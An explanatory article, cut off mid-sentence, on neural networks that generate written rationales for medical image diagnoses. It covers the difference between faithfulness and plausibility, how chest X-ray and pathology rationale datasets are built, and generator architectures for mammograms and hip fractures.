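# Neural networks trained to give written reasons for medical diagnoses

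## What a diagnostic rationale is and what it is meant to show

A diagnostic rationale is a short text that a medical AI system produces to explain why it gave a diagnosis. These systems are neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from fitting millions of numbers to example cases. Most of them take images as input, such as mammograms, chest X-rays or microscope slides of tissue. Nobody can read a reason off the fitted numbers, so some researchers train the network to write one, hoping that clinicians can use it to judge the diagnosis. Papers also call such a text a textual justification or a natural language explanation. However, a network can learn to write what a radiologist would have written about a diagnosis, even if it computed that diagnosis in a very different way.

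### Four outputs for one chest X-ray

Take an invented but ordinary case. A patient with a fever and a cough has a frontal chest X-ray, and the film shows a white patch low in the right lung. Radiologists call such a patch a consolidation: fluid or pus has filled the air spaces, and the filled lung looks white on the film. The patient has pneumonia. A computer system could return any of these:

- **A label.** "Pneumonia", perhaps with a probability of 0.77.
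- **A saliency map.** The same film under a heatmap of the regions that most affected the output, here warmest over the lower right lung.
- **A descriptive sentence,** as in a radiology report. "There is a consolidation in the right lower lobe."
- **A rationale.** "The consolidation in the right lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia."

A rationale differs from a description by only a few words, which tie the finding to the diagnosis. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) observed in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* that a small set of phrases, such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", reliably marks the sentences in which a radiologist explains a possible disease by something visible on the scan. The same finding can be either the evidence or the thing explained. For example, a radiologist may cite consolidation as evidence of pneumonia, or infer consolidation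 from a hazier opacity.

A rationale generator starts from a diagnosis, whereas a system that generates whole radiology reports describes what is on the film, normal or not, and does not have to account for a particular diagnosis. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) made this distinction using photographs of birds in *Generating Visual Explanations*, an early source of the idea. A description depends only on the image, a definition depends only on the category, and an explanation has to fit both. "A large bird with a white neck and black back" describes a western grebe but fits a Laysan albatross equally well; the grebe's red eye helps tell them apart. For the chest film, "pneumonia often appears as a consolidation" would be a definition, because it holds for patients in general and gives the reader no information about this patient.

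### From pixels to a sentence

A computer receives the film as a grid of brightness values, say 224 by 224. The classifier is the part of the system that turns this grid into a diagnosis. It is usually a convolutional network, which passes small numerical filters over the grid. The first filters respond to edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. The resulting numbers are called features. For *Fool Me Once?*, a study with clinicians, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a system whose classifier reduces a film to a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with 1,024 features. It then pools the cells into one list and computes scores from it.

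In the 2022 work the classifier chooses among three answers for each of ten findings: negative, uncertain or positive. A standard formula turns the three scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the pneumonia scores were 0, 1 and 2.5, the probabilities would be 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77. The system would then report pneumonia as positive, but no step in this calculation is stated as a reason for the diagnosis.

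A saliency map comes from the same calculation run backwards. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, asks how much the pneumonia score $y$ would change with each of the 1,024 feature maps $A^k$, and averages that sensitivity over the $Z = 49$ cells to get a weight for the map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

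The method sums the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero with ReLU, which gives a heatmap $G$. It then stretches the heatmap's 49 cells to cover the film, so each cell spans a square 32 pixels wide.

The generator, the part that writes the rationale, works word by word. Its inputs are the image features $x$, the classifier's predictions $y$ and the name of the diagnosis $d$ to explain. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the words so far:

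$$p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x, y, d)$$

The generator adds the most probable word, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and repeats until it produces an end marker. Every word therefore depends on both the film and the patterns in the sentences that the generator learned from. Because "right lower lobe" is a stock phrase in radiology, a generator can produce it with little information from the image.

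A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. The 2024 system is a small one, with a classifier network at the front and a text generator at the back. Larger models answer free questions such as "Does this patient have pneumonia?", and their diagnosis can itself be generated text. Chain-of-thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, a rationale system for chest X-rays, distinguish models that explain first from models that predict first. They also separate out the post-hoc case, in which the classifier was already trained and stays unchanged. A post-hoc rationale cannot have helped to produce the diagnosis, so it is at best an accurate report on it.

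### Four properties that come apart

Suppose that the pneumonia score for the example film came mostly from lettering in the corner, which the hospital put on films taken at the bedside of very sick patients. The diagnosis is right, but the classifier reached it through a shortcut. What would a good rationale be in this case?

Whether a rationale is good depends on which quality one wants from it. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the diagnosis. "A consolidation in the left lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia" is plausible to anyone who has not checked the film closely, but it names the wrong side, no part of the image supports it, and it has nothing to do with the lettering.

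Explanation correctness is how accurately the clinical facts in a rationale describe the patient's image. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate it on a seven-point scale, separately from the correctness of the diagnosis. The two can differ. In one of their cases the model wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) but gave highly rated explanations, while in another it correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but gave poor ones. For the example film, "the heart is not enlarged, which suggests pneumonia" could state a true fact, but no radiologist would accept it as a reason. If the system also highlighted a shoulder as the supporting region, the link to the image would be wrong too.

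That link is grounding, the connection between a statement in the rationale and the part of the image that supports it. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) pointed out that earlier generators wrote convincing sentences but had no step to correct text that the image did not support. Its own method ranks candidate phrases by how well they match regions of the picture. Grounding overlaps with correctness, since a statement that a region fully supports is also true, but a rationale can contain a well-grounded phrase and still make a false claim. A system could tie "the white area in the right lower lobe" to exactly the right patch and then call the patch a broken rib, which is false, unconvincing as a sign of pneumonia, and unrelated to the lettering.

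Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what produced the model's diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating it from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the usual reference. Here the faithful rationale would be "Pneumonia, because of the lettering in the corner." It names no clinical finding, would persuade nobody, and has no grounding if the system marks no region. Yet it is the only one of these sentences from which a hospital could learn that the classifier may fail on films without the lettering.

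Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even experienced doctors cannot spot an unfaithful rationale, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking readers whether a rationale is good therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Most medical rationale systems learn from human-written explanations, and the same paper finds that this favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

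When a classifier makes a wrong diagnosis, its computation has by definition departed from a competent radiologist's, so a rationale modelled on the radiologist's sentence will misreport that computation. Rio-Torto and colleagues give a milder example in which the radiologist's sentence cites a lung opacity that the classifier had not predicted. They think the generated rationale should leave the opacity out, even though it is on the film.

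Some of the confusion comes from the aims of the first systems. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model determined its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because they considered it more useful to people who do not know computer vision. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) aimed to provide both, using a sentence as the justification and a map of the network's attention as the introspective part. Most medical rationales are justifications in this sense, but a clinician who reads "because" in one may well think it explains how the model reached its diagnosis.

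Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe a network's decision process in a form that can be compared directly with a sentence, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the validity of these tests as an open problem and notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, uses "faithful" for text that agrees with the input. When the input is a chest film, that meaning is closer to correctness or grounding.

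### Why prose appeals, and how few systems use it

Radiologists already justify their findings in writing, so researchers can use their reports both as a model for the output and as training data. Kayser and colleagues extracted more than 38,000 explanatory sentences from existing chest X-ray reports. Pathologists likewise write down the cell features they see on a slide. In *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) expected explanations that combine text and heatmaps to raise users' confidence because they resemble the usual clinical workflow. But more confidence is not always better, as the 2024 study found that clinicians over-relied on text explanations when the advice was wrong.

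The other motive is dissatisfaction with saliency maps. A heatmap shows how much a region affected the output, but not why. Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021) add in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* that several diagnoses can produce highlights in the same region. On the example film, a highlighted patch over the right lower lobe would look much the same for pneumonia as for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A sentence can name the finding, state how certain it is, and mention the alternative. The heatmap's advantage is that it comes from the classifier's own gradients, whereas the sentence comes from a generator that may have learned mostly from other people's prose. Heatmaps can also be unfaithful to the classifier, however, and need their own tests. DXplain, a diagnostic aid first released in 1986, instead ranks diseases using a knowledge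 base. It weighs how important each of the patient's findings is and how strongly that finding supports each disease, and it presents the supporting evidence with each diagnosis.

For all its appeal, written justification occupies a small corner of explainable medical AI. The clearest count comes from Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a scoping review of 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. In 305 of them the explanation method was an addition to an otherwise opaque model, and the review sorted these by type:

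| Type of explanation | Studies (of 305) |
|---|---|
| Visualisation, such as heatmaps | 163 |
| Scores for the importance of input features | 111 |
| Combination of types | 13 |
| Text | 7 |
| Similar or contrasting examples | 6 |
| Simplified stand-in model | 5 |

Even seven overstates the number of systems that write a reason for a diagnosis. The review's text category includes breast cancer models whose output follows BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images, and a study of GPT-4 on thyroid ultrasound. It also includes two studies that relate image features to gene activity or biological pathways, which is quite different from writing a rationale. But the review covered only cancer radiology, so it left out pathology slides and most of the chest X-ray work on rationales, which concerns conditions other than cancer.

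Other surveys give a similar picture. In 2020, Singh and colleagues gave textual justification one paragraph, based on a single study of breast masses. A year later, Salahuddin and colleagues listed "language description" as one of nine families of methods, and noted that it requires extra annotation and that generators tend to repeat sentences from their training data. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) divided textual explanations into concepts and reports, but a sentence that argues from a finding to a diagnosis doesn't clearly fit either category. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, cite a survey of 221 medical papers, most of them on visual methods. Rio-Torto and colleagues, who used the strictest count, found only three earlier medical works that generated natural language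 explanations, one of them their own. The three do not include the breast-mass study, which Kayser and colleagues had grouped with systems that fill in sentence templates and mostly add description.

Checks on whether explanations are faithful are scarcer still. Of the 193 cancer-imaging studies that reported any validation of their explanations, 104 relied on expert or user opinion and 10 used quantitative metrics. On Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such opinion tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that most of the metrics assessed the model's predictions, not the explanations. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review that also covers diagnosis from clinical data and rehabilitation, identified several studies that mention some evaluation of their explanations or feedback from clinicians, none of which had systematically validated faithfulness.

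## Obtaining rationales for a network to learn from

A network learns to write rationales by imitating examples, so it needs thousands of images, each with a diagnosis and a written reason. Hospitals have plenty of images and diagnoses but few usable reasons. Researchers obtain these in three ways. Some have people write them, which gives control over what each sentence mentions but takes a lot of time. Others extract explanatory sentences from clinical reports, which takes little work and keeps the clinicians' own wording. The newest corpora mostly come from language models, which can produce any amount of text in any format, even for images whose reports state conclusions with little argument.

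However the rationales are obtained, they exist before the network has diagnosed anything, so they cannot record how it reached its decision. As a result, Rio-Torto and colleagues note, explaining an existing classifier by imitation would require example rationales for its mistakes as well as its successes, and every classifier makes different mistakes.

### Sentences composed for the purpose

BI-RADS has standard terms for the shape of a breast mass (such as "irregular") and its margin (such as "spiculated", meaning that spikes radiate from it). Public mammogram collections often include these codes but no prose, so Lee, Kim and Ro (2019) created their own descriptions for *Generation of Multimodal Justification Using Visual Word Constraint Model*. They collected 5 to 12 alternative words or phrases for each term from medical papers, then gave each mass three sentences. Each sentence had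 to have at least ten words, use one alternative for the shape and one for the margin in place of the official terms, and include a detail specific to the image. One sentence for an irregular, spiculated mass reads "Complexly formed mass has sharp lines facing to corner of image."

Lee and colleagues used 1,815 sentences for 605 masses from a public database and 441 sentences for 147 masses from a hospital. The advantage of this method is that researchers can use the radiologist's codes to check whether a generated sentence mentions the right shape and margin.

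The example leaves out whether the mass is malignant and how the sharp lines bear on that. A reader who knows that spiculated margins often mean cancer can supply the link, but the sentence is closer to a description than a rationale. A radiologist wouldn't phrase it that way either, and Lee and colleagues do not state who wrote the sentences. There are also so few sentences that a network can memorise them, and Lee and colleagues had to design their training around this problem.

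Recording radiologists as they think aloud gives much richer text. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, asked radiologists to voice every observation, doubt and alternative while reading an X-ray. A case produced 7 to 12 minutes of audio, which filled one or two pages. By September 2025 the researchers had 100 cases.

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, did this on a far larger scale. They recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who spoke their reasoning into a web browser while tracing the relevant regions with the cursor. This produced 103,592 reasoning texts for 50,312 chest X-rays. Each text took an average of 6.9 minutes, for a total of nearly 12,000 hours.

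Even these recordings reflect more than the reader's own reasoning. The platform made the original radiology report available after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so a reader could consult another doctor's conclusion before finishing. The readers also followed a set framework, and they often disagreed. Each film had at least two readers, and agreement on whether it showed pneumonia was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for pneumothorax (air around the lung). For a diagnosis like pneumonia, it makes little sense to treat one radiologist's rationale as the correct one.

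### Sentences extracted from reports

MIMIC-NLE, the dataset that Kayser and colleagues built in 2022, takes its rationales from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,827 chest X-ray reports. The extraction works like this:

1. Keep the Findings and Impression sections of each report, which gives 1,383,533 sentences.
2. Delete sentences that contain anonymised data, or words suggesting information from outside the image. These include "prior" and "change" for the patient's history, "recommend" for advice, and "technique" for how staff took the film. About a million sentences remain.
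3. Look for 14 explanation phrases. "Suggest" is the commonest, with 19,787 occurrences in the unfiltered reports; "compatible with" has 6,025.
4. Run CheXbert, a language network that detects 14 standard chest X-ray labels in report text and marks each as positive, negative or uncertain.
5. Work out which label is the evidence and which is the diagnosis, and discard the sentence if this is unclear.
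6. Remove duplicates and studies without a frontal film.

Step 5 is the difficult one, because two labels in the same sentence need not stand in any evidential relation. With a radiologist, Kayser and colleagues drew an evidence graph, a diagram of which findings can reliably count as evidence for which diagnoses. They then inspected all 121 label combinations that occurred at least 25 times in explanatory sentences, and settled on 12 rules:

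| Evidence label | Diagnosis it explains | Needs an explanation phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| None detected | Pleural effusion, oedema, pneumothorax or other pleural disease | Yes |
| None detected | Two or more of those four, all uncertain | Yes |
| Lung opacity | Any of those four, pneumonia or atelectasis | No |
| Lung opacity | Two or more of those six, all uncertain | No |
| Lung opacity | Consolidation | No |
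| Lung opacity | Positive atelectasis with uncertain pneumonia | No |
| Consolidation | Pneumonia | No |
| Consolidation | Atelectasis and pneumonia, both uncertain | No |
| Lung opacity and consolidation | Pneumonia | No |
| Lung lesion | Pneumonia | Yes |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Oedema | Yes |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Atelectasis | Yes |

(Pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, oedema is fluid in the lung tissue, and an enlarged cardiomediastinum is a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it.)

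The rationale for the example film is "The consolidation in the right lower lobe is compatible with pneumonia." It contains none of the forbidden words, so it passes step 2. Step 3 finds "compatible with". CheXbert should detect two labels, consolidation and pneumonia. One rule covers exactly this pair, with consolidation as the evidence, and it applies whether CheXbert marks pneumonia as positive or uncertain. The sentence therefore enters the dataset as a rationale for pneumonia. It would do so even without "compatible with", because the rule for this pair does not need a phrase.

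Kayser and colleagues give this sentence as a hard case: "Right upper lobe new consolidation is compatible with atelectasis with possibly superimposed aspiration." A human reader can see that the consolidation is evidence for atelectasis. But in other reports, "atelectasis or consolidation" gives competing explanations of a third finding, so the labels alone don't show whether consolidation is evidence for atelectasis or an alternative to it. No rule covers the pair, so the extraction discards the sentence.

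The rules keep about one sentence in 23. After step 6, 38,003 rationales remain, some of which explain more than one diagnosis. One author read 100 of them and judged 92 correct, meaning that the sentence used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. Most of the errors came from CheXbert. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%, but even 85% is respectable for automatic extraction. The author checked only whether the labels fit the sentence, not whether the sentence was true of the X-ray.

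#### What is wrong with the extracted sentences

The largest defect is that lung opacity is the only evidence label in 29,115 rationales, about 77% of the total. This is partly because CheXbert, the labeller, gives the same label to a faint haze at the base of the lung and a dense patch behind the heart. The sentences themselves still differ in the location, size and appearance they describe. But a network can do fairly well by citing an opacity every time, which also distorts some of the scores that researchers use.

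Another 5,842 rationales, about 15%, have no detectable evidence label. The rules in the top two rows of the table admit them on the assumption that an explanation phrase signals some evidence outside CheXbert's vocabulary. That assumption is sometimes right. Rio-Torto and colleagues quote a sentence that infers pulmonary fibrosis (scarring) from a net-like pattern in the lungs, which is a good reason but has no matching label. But they also quote "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema," which has an explanation phrase and a diagnosis but no evidence beyond the word "findings". A quick way to spot such cases is to cover up the diagnosis and check whether the rest of the sentence mentions anything visible.

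Rio-Torto and colleagues removed every rationale without an evidence label because they could not check a generated sentence against such a rationale. This is probably the safer choice, but it removes the fibrosis sentence along with the empty ones.

Some rationales also refer to scans that the network never sees. The filter in step 2 catches "prior", "previous" and "compare", but not "again", "new" or "persistent". The fibrosis sentence begins "There is again", which nobody could know from a single film. A network trained on such text can learn how often radiologists write "again", but not when it is true. Searching the corpus for these words would find many of these sentences. The filter also deletes some usable sentences, because it removes anything containing "increase", even where "increased opacity" simply means a whiter patch.

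Kayser and colleagues asked a clinician to rate the rationales extracted for 50 chest X-rays, and the average rating was only 3.2 out of 5. They attributed this mainly to the clinician disagreeing with the radiologist who wrote the report, sometimes because the clinician lacked the patient's history, and partly to rationales that referred to earlier scans. So even a network that imitated MIMIC-NLE perfectly would write rationales that a second doctor finds mediocre.

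The dataset also leaves out negative diagnoses, on the grounds that an absent disease does not usually need a case-specific explanation. The training data therefore contains no examples of reasons why a patient does not have pneumonia.

### Text written by a language model

Written reasons are also scarce for pathology slides, and a scan of a whole tissue section can run to billions of pixels. In *PathReasoner-R1*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier pathology corpora copied the output of general-purpose language models, so the text had a plausible structure but shallow medical content. For their corpus, PathReasoner, they used a knowledge graph to constrain the language model. A knowledge graph is a network of medical concepts joined by labelled links such as "is a key feature of".

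The graph merges PrimeKG, which covers diseases, genes and symptoms, with PathoGraph, which covers the structures and appearances that pathologists see in tissue. It has 7,405 concepts and 45,200 links. The slides and reports come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. For each slide, the language model GPT-4o picks the findings out of the report. The pipeline matches these findings to concepts in the graph, and the known answer to a diagnosis in the graph. It then searches for the shortest paths between the findings and the diagnosis, favouring links that stand for supporting or contradicting evidence. GPT-4o turns these paths into a question, an answer and a chain of reasoning.

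Three filters follow. They discard a sample if:

- the reasoning contradicts the answer
- GPT-4o can guess the answer from the question alone
- GPT-4o cannot recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

This leaves 22,153 samples across ten cancer types, of which 2,000 are for testing.

The graph helps most where medicine has explicit rules. The Nottingham grade of a breast cancer, for instance, is based on the sum of three scores: how well the cells form tubules, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many are dividing. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the slide has no tubules, very abnormal nuclei and many dividing cells. The graph assigns 3 points to each, which makes grade III. The resulting text shows the sum, so a pathologist can check each score.

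The lung example is less convincing. The report describes tumour cells invading through the basement membrane, the thin layer beneath the surface cells. The graph links this invasion to squamous cell carcinoma as a "key feature". It also includes the fact that adenocarcinoma, the main alternative, forms glands and squamous cell carcinoma does not. GPT-4o combines these links into a fluent argument for squamous cell carcinoma. However, invasion through the basement membrane is a feature of invasive carcinomas in general, so it can't distinguish the two. The absence of glands could, but the argument gives only the textbook difference between the diseases, without stating that this slide has no glands.

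The three filters are unlikely to catch this. The reasoning agrees with the answer, and anyone can infer the answer from it, especially if the closing line naming the diagnosis stays in. None of the filters compares the text with the slide. A reader can find such gaps by asking, for each alternative the text excludes, which observation on the slide rules it out.

Most of the chest X-ray corpora from 2025 and 2026 also start from reports, with a language model to expand or rearrange them. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, gave GPT-4o a question, its correct answer and the report. GPT-4o planned the steps that lead to the answer, looked up the finding for each step in the report, and joined them into a chain. If the report did not mention a finding, GPT-4o entered it as normal, on the assumption that physicians do not miss abnormalities. This produced 59,000 training examples.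 Fan and colleagues then scored each chain for factuality:

$$R_f = \frac{\text{findings in the chain that match the report}}{\text{all findings in the chain}}$$

The chains scored 0.82 on average, and only those with a perfect score were kept. But the score also counts a finding as correct if the report omits it and the chain calls it normal. The chains were written on the same assumption, that omitted findings are normal, so the filter cannot detect cases where this is false. Radiologists did check the test examples against the films, and rated their factuality at 7.83 on a scale from −10 to 10.

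*Step-CoT* (2026) uses another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to fit clinicians' reports into a fixed sequence of seven reasoning steps. The designers chose this order, which may differ from the order in which the radiologist thought. Each step must be justified by the report or by a "clinically valid" inference.

Myronenko and colleagues had only 100 recorded cases, so they had a language model rewrite 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the style of the recordings. In the one example they print in full, the original report is a few lines long and mentions a small pneumothorax on the right, a chest tube, some fluid with an opacity, an enlarged heart and a clear left lung. The rewritten version adds that the windpipe is open, the ribs and collarbones are normal, and there is no free air under the diaphragm. It also puts the pneumothorax in the lower lobe, although the report gives only the side. It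 includes the words "I do see a chest tube," but the model was given only the report's text, not the X-ray.

The additions may well be true, since radiologists often leave normal findings out. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the extra length brings in noise, but bet that volume and variety will outweigh it. A network trained on such text may learn to report that it has checked the ribs whether or not it has extracted anything about them from the image. *Citrus-V* (2025) observes that the reasoning text in public datasets seldom reflects the radiologist's "true mental itinerary". To address this, it prompts a language model to go through the film region by region and cite detected boxes, so that the result reads like a radiologist's note. This improves the style, and the boxes give a reader something to check, but the language model is still inventing the reasoning.

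### Does the source of the text matter?

Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained the same vision-language model on the same images with different text, and tested its diagnoses on 600 films from two other collections, half of them normal:

| Training text | Accuracy overall | On normal films | On films with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.3% | 76.3% | 4.3% |
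| Radiologists' spoken reasoning | 52.3% | 55.7% | 49.0% |
| Ordinary reports | 50.5% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Reasoning written by GPT 5.2 | 25.0% | 33.0% | 17.0% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on spoken reasoning works better than training on reports, but the difference is under two percentage points and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely (48–56% and 46–55%). Reports did better on one of the two collections. On this evidence, it is hard to justify 12,000 hours of recording for diagnostic accuracy alone. The recordings have other uses, though, since a model trained on ordinary reports doesn't learn to write out its reasoning.

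The synthetic text did much worse, but that may not be true of all synthetic text. Sharma and colleagues say GPT 5.2 wrote reasoning for the images, and do not mention giving it the diagnosis. If it had to work out the diagnosis itself, the model would have been trained on its errors. Consistent with this, radiologists in a separate blind comparison on 300 films rated the factuality of GPT 5.2's reasoning at 4.19 out of 5, against 4.88 for the human recordings. Sharma and colleagues also caution that newer models could change the ranking. *S-Chain* (2025) found a related fault in reasoning by an older model, GPT-4.1, which often misplaced or left out the boxes meant to mark the evidence.

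Dataset builders can avoid wrong diagnoses by giving the rationale writer the answer. For *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each chest film with the name of the abnormality and an expert-checked box around it, and wrote 150 to 250 words of clinical reasoning. But a writer that already has the answer only has to justify it. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) builds its corpus, MedChain, in a similar way for CT, MRI, ultrasound and pathology. It acknowledges that the final writer sees the annotated box, so the text explains the annotated answer and is "not a faithful record of how any model found it". One medical expert reviewed 2,000 of these rationales for plausibility, consistency and agreement with the target, and accepted 1,965.

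The 98% acceptance rate is good evidence that the rationales are plausible, but much weaker evidence that the model writing them used the image, because a capable model could produce an acceptable argument from the label and general medical knowledge. A better test would be to give the model some deliberately wrong labels. If it justifies those just as fluently, its rationales for the correct labels are weak evidence that it found support for them in the image.

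## Building and training a network that diagnoses and explains

A network that explains its diagnoses produces both a diagnosis and a written rationale from one image. Its designers must decide which output comes first and what information the network uses to produce each. These decisions limit how faithful the rationale can be, no matter how good the training examples are.

Most systems follow one of four arrangements. (A frozen classifier is one whose numbers stay fixed while the generator learns.)

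| Arrangement | The diagnosis depends on | The text depends on | How the two can come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose, then explain, with a frozen classifier | The image | The classifier's features, often with its diagnosis | The text can draw on features that had no effect on the diagnosis |
| Diagnose, then explain, training both parts together | The image, through features that serve both tasks | The same features and the diagnosis | Some features can serve the text and others the diagnosis |
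| Explain, then diagnose | The text, usually with the image | The image, often with a candidate diagnosis | The diagnosis step can ignore most of the text |
| Select part of the input, then diagnose | The selected part alone | The whole input | The selection can act as a code for the answer |

For the chest film whose pneumonia score came mostly from lettering in the corner, the generator in either diagnose-first arrangement can describe the consolidation and omit the lettering. A system that diagnoses from a selected part of the film can use the lettering only if its selection includes it.

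### Adding a generator to a finished classifier

The least disruptive option is to attach a text generator to a classifier that already works. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues did this for hip fractures in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018). Their classifier detected fractures on pelvic X-rays about as well as a radiologist, with an AUC of 0.994. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

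The original reports varied too much in style to imitate easily. A radiologist therefore labelled all 4,010 fractures with a few standard terms for how far the bone had shifted, whether it had broken into fragments and whether one part had been driven into another. This took under three hours, because describing a known fracture is much easier than finding one. A template combined these terms with the fracture's location to make sentences with a total vocabulary of only 26 words. The generator learned to produce these sentences from the classifier's last grid of features.

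A radiologist then reviewed the output for 200 test fractures. The generated sentences described the character of the break appropriately in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the original reports, which often left it out. The generated sentences did worse on location, at 90% compared with 99%.

This is a good result for a classifier that had only learned to tell broken hips from intact ones. Gale and colleagues argue that a well-trained network will already have learned the features that explain its decisions. Their experiment shows that the features contain enough information to describe a fracture, but not that the diagnosis depended on that information, since the generator learned its own way of using the grid. The generator also doesn't receive the diagnosis, so the system could report a fracture and print "No fracture was identified on this study" beneath it.

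Five doctors also scored explanations for 30 of the cases, on a scale from 1 to 10. Saliency maps averaged 4.4, sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. The doctors had to imagine that each diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, but all 30 patients really had a fracture, so the scores don't measure whether a sentence would help a doctor catch a mistake. Gale and colleagues concede that human explanations are often post-hoc too and may misdescribe how the person decided, but they argue that doctors accept such explanations from each other. That is a reason to aim for plausibility, which is what the ratings measured.

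### Giving the generator the diagnosis

The mammogram system that Lee and colleagues built in 2019 also keeps its classifier frozen, but it passes the diagnosis to the generator. The classifier is VGG16, a standard convolutional network, which Lee and colleagues first trained to separate malignant from benign masses. The system works as follows:

1. The classifier turns the image $I$ into features $f_v(n,m,k)$, where $n$ and $m$ give the position on a grid and $k$ is the number of the feature.

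2. It computes a diagnosis from them, $\hat{y}_d = \{p_{\text{benign}}, p_{\text{malignant}}\}$.

3. A small network $E$ converts the diagnosis into one weight per feature, and the system multiplies every feature by its weight:

$$\alpha^{\text{embed}} = E(\hat{y}_d), \qquad f_{\text{embed}}(n,m,k) = f_v(n,m,k)\,\alpha^{\text{embed}}(k)$$

A diagnosis of "malignant" could, for example, strengthen a feature that responds to sharp lines.

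4. Another network $G$ gives each position a score $a(n,m)$. Softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, converts these into shares of attention:

$$\alpha^{\text{vis}}(n,m) = \frac{e^{a(n,m)}}{\sum_{n',m'} e^{a(n',m')}}$$

This is the attention map, which the system displays as its visual justification.

5. A third network $T$ combines the weighted features with a version that emphasises the high-attention positions:

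$$f_{\text{text}} = T\big(f_{\text{embed}}\,\alpha^{\text{vis}}\,\alpha^{\text{embed}} + f_{\text{embed}}\big)$$

6. An LSTM, a network that carries a running summary $h_t$ from word to word, writes the sentence:

$$h_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(f_{\text{text}}, w_{t-1}, h_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of probabilities for the next word.

Because the classifier stays frozen, explaining costs no diagnostic accuracy. On the public mammograms its AUC was 0.918 with or without the generator.

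The attention map shows which regions contributed most to the sentence. The classifier may have relied on other regions, because the system computes the map in step 4, after the diagnosis, using networks that play no part in it.

### Why the generator copied its training sentences

The usual way to train a generator is to compare it with the reference sentence word by word. Lee and colleagues call the total error $L_D$. Despite its letter, it concerns only the text and not the diagnosis:

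$$L_D = \sum_t -\log p(\text{correct word at position } t)$$

A generator trained on this error alone mostly repeated sentences it had memorised. Of the 121 sentences it wrote for the public test set, only 5 were not already in the training set.

The word-by-word error encourages the generator to memorise sentences. Suppose the reference sentence has "sharp lines" and the generator gives "sharp" a probability of only 0.1 because it gives "spiky" a higher one. The penalty is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$, although "spiky" would describe the mass equally well. With just 484 training masses, memorising whole sentences is an effective way to avoid such penalties. But a memorised sentence may contain details from someone else's mammogram, such as "facing to corner of image", that probably don't apply to the new mass.

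Lee and colleagues added a second error that depends on meaning. They trained a separate network, the visual word constraint model, to read a sentence and predict the shape and margin of the mass it describes. While the generator is learning, this model reads each generated sentence, and the system compares its two predictions with the radiologist's codes:

$$L_C = L_{\text{shape}} + L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L = L_D + \alpha L_C$$

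Both parts of $L_C$ are again negative logarithms of the probability of the right answer. Lee and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 2 after some experimenting. If the generator writes "spiky lines", the constraint model might give a spiculated margin a probability of 0.9, which adds only $2 \times 0.11 = 0.2$ to the error. If the generator writes "smooth edges", the probability might be 0.02, and the penalty rises to 7.8. The generator can therefore vary its wording with little penalty, as long as the clinical meaning is right.

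The effect on copying was large:

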